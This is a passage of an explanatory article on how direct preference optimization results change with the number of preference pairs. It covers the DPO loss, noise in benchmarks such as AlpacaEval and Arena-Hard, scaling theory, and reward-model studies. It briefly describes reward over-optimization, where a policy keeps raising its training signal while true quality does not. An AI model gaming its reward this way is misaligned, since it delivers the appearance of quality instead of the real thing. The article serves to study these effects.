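# How the results of direct preference optimization change with the number of preference pairs

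## Preference pairs, direct preference optimization and how its gains are measured

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The choice may be made by people, by another language model acting as a judge, or by a fixed rule, for instance always choosing the larger model's answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler way to achieve what reinforcement learning from human feedback already had. Developers of open language models have since made it a regular stage of training.

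How much a team would gain by going from 5,000 preference pairs to 500,000 depends on what a single pair does to a model, what else changes when the set grows, and how small a gain the usual tests can detect. Published training sets lie between these sizes, mostly towards the upper end. Rafailov and colleagues drew on a public collection of 170,000 dialogues. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 pairs and a 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a set with 200,000 prompts. These figures don't prove that the models needed so much data.

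### What one pair does to the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities. DPO usually starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. The developer trains one copy of this model, called the policy, and keeps a second copy, called the reference model, frozen to measure how much the policy's probabilities have changed.

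To turn comparisons into a training signal, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. So even at a lead of 2, about one label in eight goes to the worse answer, which is ordinary noise under this model.

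The older approach had two stages. Developers first fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from the reference model's. This problem has a known exact solution. The best policy π* gives each answer y to prompt x the probability

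π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by solving the equation for the reward instead, which gives r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing but the policy and the reference model, and one can train on it directly. For a single pair the DPO loss is

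loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

with x the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected answer, π the policy and π₀ the reference model. Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The quantity β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] is the implicit reward of an answer: positive if the policy has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, negative if less likely. The number β sets how much reward a given shift in probability counts for.

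In an example with invented numbers, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log probability of −120 and the rejected answer −110. (Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so natural logarithms are more convenient.) Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. After some updates, the policy gives the chosen answer −115 and the rejected answer −125. The log ratios are now +5 and −15, so the implicit rewards are +0.5 and −1.5, and the margin between them is 2. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the loss has fallen to 0.127.

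The loss depends only on the margin. A policy with log probabilities of −125 for the chosen answer and −135 for the rejected one would have log ratios of −5 and −25. The margin and the loss would therefore be the same, even though the chosen answer would be less likely than before training.

The size of each pair's push on the model comes from the gradient of the loss, the direction and strength of the change that training makes to the parameters. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

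∇loss = −β · σ( r̂(x,y⁻) − r̂(x,y⁺) ) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(…) in front of it is the pair's weight, which starts at 0.5 in the example. It falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and would be 0.018 at a margin of 4. If the policy ranked the pair wrongly, with a margin of −2, the weight would be 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that the method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

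If the first few thousand of the team's 500,000 pairs teach the policy to rank most of the others correctly, the others will get small weights and change little, so the loss itself produces some diminishing returns. However, a pair can also get a large weight because its label is wrong. When the policy favours the better answer by a margin of 2, a mislabelled pair gets more than seven times the weight of a correctly labelled one. Late in a long run, a good part of the remaining gradient may come from wrong labels that the policy would do better to ignore.

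### Four quantities that go by the name of data size

Papers vary "the amount of preference data" in different ways. The pair count is the number of preference pairs in the training set, before any repetition. The number of unique prompts can be far smaller, because one prompt can supply several pairs. UltraFeedback, a widely used public set, has four answers for each of about 64,000 prompts, enough to form six different pairs per prompt. Lambert and colleagues added such combinations to build sets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs that all contained the same 64,000 prompts.

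An epoch is one pass over the set of pairs, and an update step is one change to the model's parameters, computed from a batch of pairs. The number of steps equals the number of pairs times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. Many DPO experiments use one epoch and batches of 128. *SimPO* (2024), which tested DPO alongside rival methods, tried batches of 32, 64 and 128 and one to three epochs. It found that a batch of 128 with a single epoch generally worked best. Lambert and colleagues chose the same values for their final models.

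| Pair count | Update steps (one epoch, batch of 128) |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39 |
| 60,000 | 469 |
| 271,409 | 2,120 |
| 500,000 | 3,906 |

Under the usual recipe, a larger set of preference pairs also means a longer training run. Going from 5,000 to 500,000 pairs gives the model a hundred times as many updates, so if the model improves, the cause could be the new information, the extra training or both. A decline is also hard to attribute, because more updates can move the policy further from the reference model and into over-optimization, where the training signal keeps improving but true quality does not.

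The length of training can change DPO's results even when the preference pairs stay the same. In one comparison, Lambert and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with a variant of DPO that divides each log ratio by the length of the answer. They changed only the number of epochs, keeping the learning rate fixed and the batch size at 32. The starting model averaged 55.7 across their benchmarks. One epoch raised the average to 57.3, while three epochs lowered it to 53.4. With a learning rate one fifth as large, three epochs gave 56.1. These are single runs, but the average differed by nearly four points without any new pairs, so a change in score as pairs are added may partly reflect the amount of training rather than the information in the pairs.

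It is hard to separate the effect of more pairs from the effect of more training steps. Matching the 3,906 steps of the large set with only 5,000 pairs would take a hundred epochs, which no one would recommend. The first 39 steps of the large run can't substitute for the small run either, because their learning rates differ. Developers typically raise the learning rate over the first tenth of a run and lower it afterwards, so at step 39 the large run is still warming up, whereas the small run has finished. Olmo 3 does not try to separate the two effects. It trains for one epoch and searches over dataset size as it does over learning rates, on the grounds that stopping early matters for good preference training. This is sensible in practice, but the chosen size then reflects how long to train as much as how much data the model could use.

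### Win rates, fixed answers and safety rates

The most common measure of a DPO model is its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to another model's. The judge is usually itself a language model, because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human raters on summaries of forum posts. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 67% of comparisons involving DPO, and the humans agreed with one another on 65%. GPT-4's judgments also depended on the prompt. Against the same opponent, it put DPO's win rate at 47% under a simple prompt and at 54% under one that also asked which summary was more concise, compared with 58% from human raters.

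DPO papers report the AlpacaEval 2 win rate more often than any other. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the benchmark's 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

The judge tends to prefer long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be either concise or detailed, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate, as if both answers had been equally long.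 After this correction, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length control matters because DPO often changes how much a model writes. In one *SimPO* setting, the average AlpacaEval answer was 62% longer from the DPO model than from the SFT model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression used to correct for length needs both long and short answers from a model to estimate the effect of length, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. The score could therefore be inaccurate for a model whose answers have all become long.

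Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, drew them from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries, keeping those that required skills such as domain knowledge and problem-solving. The judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour a position. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the 1,000 verdicts into a score. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87.4% of model pairs, against 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval. It should distinguish DPO runs that share a starting point less reliably, because they differ far less than leading models from different companies.

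Some papers report Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, instead of win rates, but either measure can be converted to the other. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 14 points to about 52%.

Benchmarks with fixed answers can be scored without subjective judgment. GSM8K and MATH consist of mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, HumanEval of programming tasks that a test suite can check, and IFEval of instructions that a program can verify, such as a required word count. Safety rates are also shares, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request or resists an attempt to trick it. Lambert and colleagues average six safety tests.

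These measures can move in opposite directions under the same training, so a claim that more pairs help means little unless it names the test. When Lambert and colleagues applied DPO to their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 30.4% to 49.8%, but its MATH score fell from 63.4% to 59.9% and its safety average from 87.7% to 85.5%. *SimPO* reports a larger drop in mathematics after DPO on Llama 3 Instruct, with GSM8K falling from 68.7% to 49.8% while the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 26.0% to 40.3%. Mathematics scores can also rise. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* went from 66.2% to 70.7% on the AIME 2025 competition problems after DPO with pairs built to contrast strong and weak reasoning.

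### How large a difference has to be

Each of these scores is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. If a model's true win rate is p and the test has n prompts, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For AlpacaEval, with a win rate p near 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/805) = 0.0176, or about 1.8 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. For a measured win rate of 50%, that interval is roughly 46.5% to 53.5%.

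The formula assumes that each prompt yields a plain win or loss. AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities, which vary less, so the actual error is somewhat smaller. *SimPO* reports a standard error of 1.4 points for a DPO model with a raw win rate of 37.9%, where the formula would give 1.7.

A scaling curve compares models, and the difference between two models' scores has its own error. If the scores are treated as independent, their errors combine to √2 × 1.8, or 2.5 points, and a gap must reach 4.9 points to be significant at the 95% confidence level. This overstates the error, because both models answered the same prompts and tend to do badly on the same ones. A paired analysis removes this shared difficulty by taking the difference prompt by prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error of a difference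 is about equal to the ordinary error of one model's score. On AlpacaEval, this lowers the threshold to about 3.5 points.

| Test | Prompts | Standard error near 50% | Clear difference, paired | Clear difference, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 10.8 |

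All errors and differences are in percentage points, computed from the formula above and Wang's rule for one answer per prompt. The row for Arena-Hard counts 500 prompts rather than 1,000 verdicts because two verdicts on the same pair of answers are not independent. Miller found that ignoring such clusters on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, made the standard error a third of its correct value.

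By this standard, the rise from 26.0% to 40.3% is clearly real. If doubling the number of pairs raises the score by 2 points, a single AlpacaEval run is not enough to distinguish that rise from no change. Detecting a true difference of 1 point would take about 9,600 prompts.

Part of the noise comes from the model's answers, since language models usually pick their words with some randomness. *Olmo 3* measured this by evaluating 14 models three times each. The scores of an unchanged model had a standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, 1.48 on the science test GPQA, 0.88 on IFEval and 0.25 on MATH. Two evaluations of the same model on AlpacaEval would therefore typically differ by almost 2 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, warns that a model's score can vary between runs by more than the published gap between two models. This variation is already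 included in the 1.8 points, and averaging several answers per prompt reduces it. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the detectable difference on HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The rest of the noise comes from the choice of prompts, and re-running the same test does not remove it.

Error bars, where papers report them, may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for a reported standard error of 1.4 points, the true standard error would be between 2.3 and 3.5 points.

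Two training runs on identical data also produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed sets, among other things, the order of the examples. When Lambert and colleagues repeated their SFT stage with different seeds, five runs at 8 billion parameters gave benchmark averages between 59.8 and 60.1, but three runs at 70 billion gave 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. The spread for DPO may be different. Still, a curve with one training run at each pair count can easily have a bump or dip of a point or two that would disappear with a second seed, even if the evaluation were perfect.

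## How much a learned reward gains from more comparisons

Theory gives some idea of the shape a scaling curve should have beneath this noise. Most of the work concerns reward models, the separate scoring models used in the older two-stage approach. Researchers can train one on a chosen number of preference pairs, use it to pick answers, and check how good those answers are without training a policy. DPO has no separate reward-modeling stage, so the results only partly apply to it.

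### Early measurements with an artificial judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much for as many measurements as they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized answers against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the proxy's highest-scoring answer is kept. Finally, they scored the results with the gold model.

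With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more pairs, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer pairs to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that other internal findings contradicted this. They also tested whether small sets did poorly because they gave too few training steps. Four passes over the same pairs gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many pairs raised it substantially. The gain for reward models therefore came from new information, but DPO experiments usually cannot separate the effect of new information from that of extra training steps.

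"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives formulas for how the gold reward model's score depends on KL divergence and on the size of the proxy reward model, but it reports no equally clean relationship for the number of preference pairs.

### The square-root-log law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the missing formula. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

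√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the pair count, log is the natural logarithm, and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference model that the policy may reach. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain.

The formula comes from a deliberately simple model with a large set of possible answers. Each answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each answer is admissible with probability p. When p is small, few of the answers compared for other prompts are useful for this one. The policy uses the labels on M pairs to pick an answer from the admissible set. The gain is the average reward of its picks minus μ, the average reward for a policy with no information about rewards.

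The upper bound has two halves. To beat μ, the policy must shift probability towards high-reward answers, and this costs KL divergence. For any positive number t, a standard inequality from information theory gives

t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

where the last term comes from the bell curve. Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the right side smallest, √(2K)/σ, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The other half concerns the data. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, and the labels carry no information about the rest, so picking an answer from the rest earns μ on average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best admissible answer among those compared, of which there are on average at most 2pM. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly: the best of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The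 same calculation as before turns this into gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), and together the halves give

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The argument does not depend on how the policy uses the pairs, so within this model the bound applies to DPO as much as to any other method.

Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that nearly reaches this bound. They compare each of about √(2M) answers with every other, which gives a complete ranking. A million pairs are enough to rank about 1,414 answers. For a given prompt, the policy draws at random as many of the admissible ranked answers as its budget allows, up to e^K, and picks the best. With K = 5 it could draw 148. If the labels are noisy, the share of comparisons that an answer wins replaces its exact rank, and the resulting loss vanishes as the ranked set grows. The gain, like the bound, grows as the square root of a logarithm, here log(p√(2M)).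 Since log √M is half of log M, the bound is larger than this gain by a factor of about √2 when both budgets are large.

The growth with M is very slow.

| Pair count M | √(log M) | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 3.04 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.32 |

A thousand times as many pairs raises the value by 41%. Going from 5,000 pairs to 500,000 raises it from 2.92 to 3.62, or 24%. These percentages assume that every pair is relevant to every prompt. If p, the share of pairs relevant to a given prompt, is 1%, the same increase takes the number of relevant pairs from 50 to 5,000, and the value rises by 48%. Adding pairs therefore raises the value by a larger percentage when each pair is relevant to fewer prompts.

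The budget K, which limits how far the policy may move from the reference model, matters just as much. At K = 8, log M exceeds K beyond about 3,000 pairs, and more pairs then don't help unless K also rises. With p at 1%, this happens at about 300,000 pairs. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with log(pM). A DPO team sets K only indirectly, through β, the learning rate and the number of steps, so a team that keeps cautious settings while enlarging its dataset may see a plateau that has little to do with the data.

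### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula in a larger version of the gold-and-proxy experiment. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote answers to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers for each prompt. The proxies were Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained for a single pass on between 600 and 300,000 pairs. Every training set had 300 pairs per prompt, so the smallest covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000.

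They tested the proxies on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each, and optimized in two ways. The first was best-of-N, with N up to 8,192. The second gave each answer in the pool a probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled proxy reward. This is the optimal policy π* from which Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss, restricted to the pool. For every proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward that any N or any scaling produced, then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to ten proxies at a time. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for.

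| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or to √M. It provides much weaker evidence for choosing between √(log M) and log M, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 pairs, √(log M) departs from a straight line in log M by at most 4% of its total rise. With the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. With the larger proxies and exact labels, √(log M) fits better, and the difference is significant at the 5% level in paired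 tests.

The choice between log M and its square root has only a modest effect on planning. Suppose a team has measured the rise from 600 to 300,000 pairs and wants to know how much it would gain from a hundredfold increase, to 30 million. Log M predicts a further 74% of the measured rise and the square root of log M predicts 59%, so under both the gain is smaller than the rise already measured.

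The noisy labels came from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the exact ones. The logarithmic trend still held, which is encouraging for anyone with imperfect annotators. However, these errors were random deviations from one judge's consistent preferences, so they could average out, unlike errors that are all biased in the same direction.

Several other features of the experiment limit the conclusions it can support. The theorem treats answers as independent, so comparing two of them gives no information about a third. Every test answer was new to the proxies, so the theorem, read literally, would predict no gain. The good fit is therefore an empirical pattern that the theory suggested but doesn't fully explain. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to a K of about 8, so with p = 1 the simple formula predicts that the gain would level off near 3,000 pairs, but the measured gain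 kept rising to 300,000. Either p is far below 1 in practice or the useful number of pairs grows more like √M, as in the constructed dataset. True rewards also weren't quite bell-shaped, since the distributions for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined had a longer tail on the low side.

The largest gap for DPO is that the experiments did not include training a policy. Best-of-N selection and reweighting both choose among answers the reference model has written, and the experimenters could use the gold reward to find the best N. DPO changes the model's parameters, has no gold reward to show when to stop training, and may not reach π*. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

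### A bound for DPO that depends on the variety of values

In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (NeurIPS 2025), Im and Li (2024) give a theoretical result for DPO itself, on how many pairs it needs when the data expresses many different values. Their running example is a set of statements that do or do not fit a persona, such as a risk-averse one, and the model must learn whether to agree with each statement.

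In their model, the prompts for each value form two tight clusters in the language model's internal space, one for statements that fit the value and one for statements that conflict with it. The direction that separates one value's clusters is at right angles to the direction for any other value. Training adjusts only the last layer, and every answer is a single token, the same for all prompts in a cluster.

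Im and Li then follow the implicit-reward margin of each pair through training. A pair speeds up the learning of another to the extent that the two share answers and have similar internal representations. Pairs about unrelated values therefore barely help each other. With V values in the data, each receives about 1/V of the training signal, and its margins grow V times more slowly. After a short, fixed stretch of training, the share of new pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly is at most

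error ≤ 2VQ² · e^(−Q/45)

where Q is the number of training pairs in each cluster. For ten values, the bound falls below 5% at Q = 880, which makes 17,600 pairs over the twenty clusters. For a hundred values it takes 995 per cluster, or 199,000 in all. The requirement per value grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, but the total grows slightly faster than the number of values itself.

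These figures illustrate the scaling but can't be used to decide how much data to collect. The theorem holds only with a certain probability, and at Q = 880 the main statement's formula for that probability gives a value far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem also makes favourable assumptions about the data. At that Q, the clusters can spread by no more than about 0.001 in any dimension, while their centres are a distance of 1 from the point between them. New prompts must come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and there is no guarantee for answers longer than one token.

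The qualitative prediction held in real training. When Im and Li ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B with 1 to 16 personas, the margins grew more slowly as the number of personas increased, whether they trained the last layer or the whole model. Across three language models, a linear fit on the number of personas accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in test error.

The two theories concern different quantities, so an error that vanishes exponentially in one is compatible with a gain that keeps growing slowly in the other. A model can finish learning to rank two ordinary answers correctly, especially if the labels are clean. Picking the best of thousands of answers depends on fine distinctions among the very good ones, which a model can always learn a little better. Im and Li's result also suggests that a dataset might remain useful as it grows because the added pairs may concern values or topics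 that the earlier ones left out.

### Reward models trained on millions of pairs

Two teams have trained reward models on far more pairs than any experiment above. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question with different vote totals. The team had first compared models trained on 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and those trained on StackExchange did best on all five benchmark averages. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the full set for one pass and tracked the loss on twelve test sets.

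| Kind of test | Content | Effect of more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Good-looking answers with factual errors, or answers that are off-topic or incomplete | Loss falls as a power law at all three model sizes |
| Objective (6 sets) | Code, mathematics, knowledge and instructions with checkable answers | No gain at 1.5B; mixed at 7B; steady gains at 72B |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Preferences of site visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Loss soon levels off or rises at every size |

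On objective questions, more pairs seem to help larger models more. The 7B model improved slightly on two objective tests and got worse on two harder ones, so a team that tested only a small model might conclude that millions of pairs are useless.

Wang and colleagues attribute the subjective result partly to style. Early in training, the model already ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second grew with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The model thus learned to favor longer answers almost at once, and most of the long run went into learning the exceptions. As its preference for length weakened, its rankings agreed less with those of judges who like long answers. Controlling for style revealed an advantage for the 72B model over the 7B one on most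 of these tests, but more pairs still brought no improvement, and the team does not explain why.

The same conflict appeared when the reward models picked the best of 256 answers from a 7B chat model. With the 72B reward model, AlpacaEval scores peaked after 0.6 million pairs, whereas Arena-Hard scores kept improving until 10 million. Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard mentions conciseness in its instructions to the judge. The number of pairs at which learning appears to stop can therefore differ more than tenfold depending on the judge.

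The forum pairs also partly substituted for more specific ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7B reward models on three ordinary preference sets, with and without the StackExchange stage first, and again tested them by best-of-N on Arena-Hard. The StackExchange stage added 4.4 points with a set of 7,000 pairs, 4.2 with 100,000 and 2.2 with 800,000. The 2.2-point gain is too small to be sure of with 500 prompts.

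Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected even more pairs, 40 million from public sources, and found that most of the benefit depended on cleaning them. In each round, human annotators checked a small set with search engines and other tools. Language models labelled a larger set using the human-checked pairs as examples, and the team looked for new pairs similar to those that the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, they processed the rest without further human work, using reward models trained on the earlier rounds to choose which pairs to keep, relabel or discard.

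After the first eight rounds, the original pairs had raised the reward model's benchmark average from 70.0 to 72.2. Filtering the same pool raised it from 71.0 to 79.0, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers in pairs with apparently wrong labels raised it from 73.0 to 83.0. When the team repeated the procedure without human guidance, the score levelled off between 74 and 75. A further 12 million unfiltered pairs did not raise the reward model's score above its starting point.

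A reward model trained on all the public sets together averaged 68.9, against 69.4 for one trained on the best single set. Liu and colleagues call this a decrease, but elsewhere they treat scores that differ by up to 0.6 as similar, so it is safer to say that pooling brought no gain. By contrast, roughly 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset, were enough for an 8B model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

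Agreement with subjective preferences may still improve with more data, even though WorldPM's subjective curves were flat. The Skywork model trained on 26 million curated pairs agreed with human votes from Chatbot Arena 77.3% of the time, against 64.2% for the best earlier open models. Part of this gain may come from training on data that resembles the test. Among the public datasets that Liu and colleagues tried one at a time, the two that produced the highest scores on this test both consisted of Chatbot Arena votes. Still, the result suggests that WorldPM's flat curves more likely reflect a mismatch between StackExchange voters and the judges than a general limit.

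This considerably limits where the square-root-log law applies. In the experiment behind the law, one gold model labeled every pair, so each new pair added information about the same target. A pool of public datasets mixes labels from many judges, some careless or biased, so its pair count overstates the information it holds. Forty million pairs from such a pool may contain fewer useful comparisons than a consistent set of 400,000.

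### From a better reward model to a better DPO policy

Even when more pairs improve a reward model, the DPO policy may not improve. Ordinary DPO has only an implicit reward, which seems to learn less from the same data than an explicit reward model does. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), the explicit reward model ranked 80%, 70% and 62% of pairs correctly on three datasets, while the implicit reward ranked 78%, 62% and 57% correctly. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports a similar gap for summaries of forum posts, at three model sizes and with four random seeds.

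Ranking accuracy is a poor guide to what the policy will write because it depends only on the margin between the two answers in a pair. When DPO makes both answers less likely, the probability they lose goes to other answers, which may not appear in any pair in the dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found little or no correlation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the policy's win rate. More pairs could therefore steadily improve the learned reward while the win rate stalls or even falls during training.

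DPO does use an explicit reward model when developers label pairs with one. A better reward model then helps only as far as it changes labels. One that goes from 70% to 75% accuracy corrects a net five labels in a hundred, and the policy may have had little to learn from those five. It also matters where the errors fall. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared reward models' test scores with human votes on the policies that DPO produced from them. Plain accuracy predicted the votes better than more elaborate measures did, and two common rank correlations barely predicted them. A reward model's low-end scores tended to predict more than its average, as one would expect if errors in a few weak areas cause most of the harm.

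Studies of other ways to use a reward model found similar results. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), benchmark scores correlated positively with the quality of best-of-32 answers, but reward models of similar accuracy gave noticeably different results. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) improved a reward model by adding data and increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters, but got surprisingly small gains from PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared eight strong reward models, all matched to the policy being trained, that scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark. The policies trained with them using PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the highest-scoring policy.

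In one counterexample, Liu and colleagues used their 8B reward model for reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B, and the average over four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9. An older reward model of the same size lowered it to 31.6. The two reward models differ by 12.3 points on *RewardBench 2*, about as much as the best and worst of the eight above, so the size of the gap does not explain why the policy benefited in this comparison but not in the earlier one.

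The best evidence that a more accurate reward model improves DPO comes from mathematics. *Libra* (2025) used reward models of differing accuracy in DPO and found that the more accurate ones consistently gave better policies. The best of them raised a 7B reasoning model from 55.5% to 57.7% on the AIME 2024 problems and from 39.2% to 43.3% on AIME 2025. An 8B model rose from 30.7% to 35.4% on AIME 2025. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so none of these gains would be convincing alone, but all three scores rose. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also found that reward models' scores on mathematics predicted human votes after DPO better than their scores on any other domain. Whether a label is wrong in mathematics doesn't depend on who judges it, whereas in chat a more accurate reward model may only agree more closely with one particular judge.

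## Measured results from a few thousand pairs to several hundred thousand

To measure how the number of pairs affects DPO itself, researchers have to train several policies that differ only in pair count and compare them on the same tests. Few have done this, because each pair count requires a full training run. Most published curves are side experiments in papers about something else. They cover the range from about 1,000 to 70,000 pairs fairly well, but there is less evidence above that.

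### The first curves, from 2024

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through SFT on 200,000 dialogues. They trained it with DPO and three related methods on subsets of a 63,000-pair version of UltraFeedback, then compared the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 10. All four methods scored best with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs and worse with larger sets. The researchers suggest that most of the alignment happens during SFT, leaving little for the preference stage to add.

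The paper uses 13 benchmarks, but it tests the effect of the number of pairs only on MT-Bench. The result therefore concerns conversation, and results for mathematics or factual knowledge might differ.

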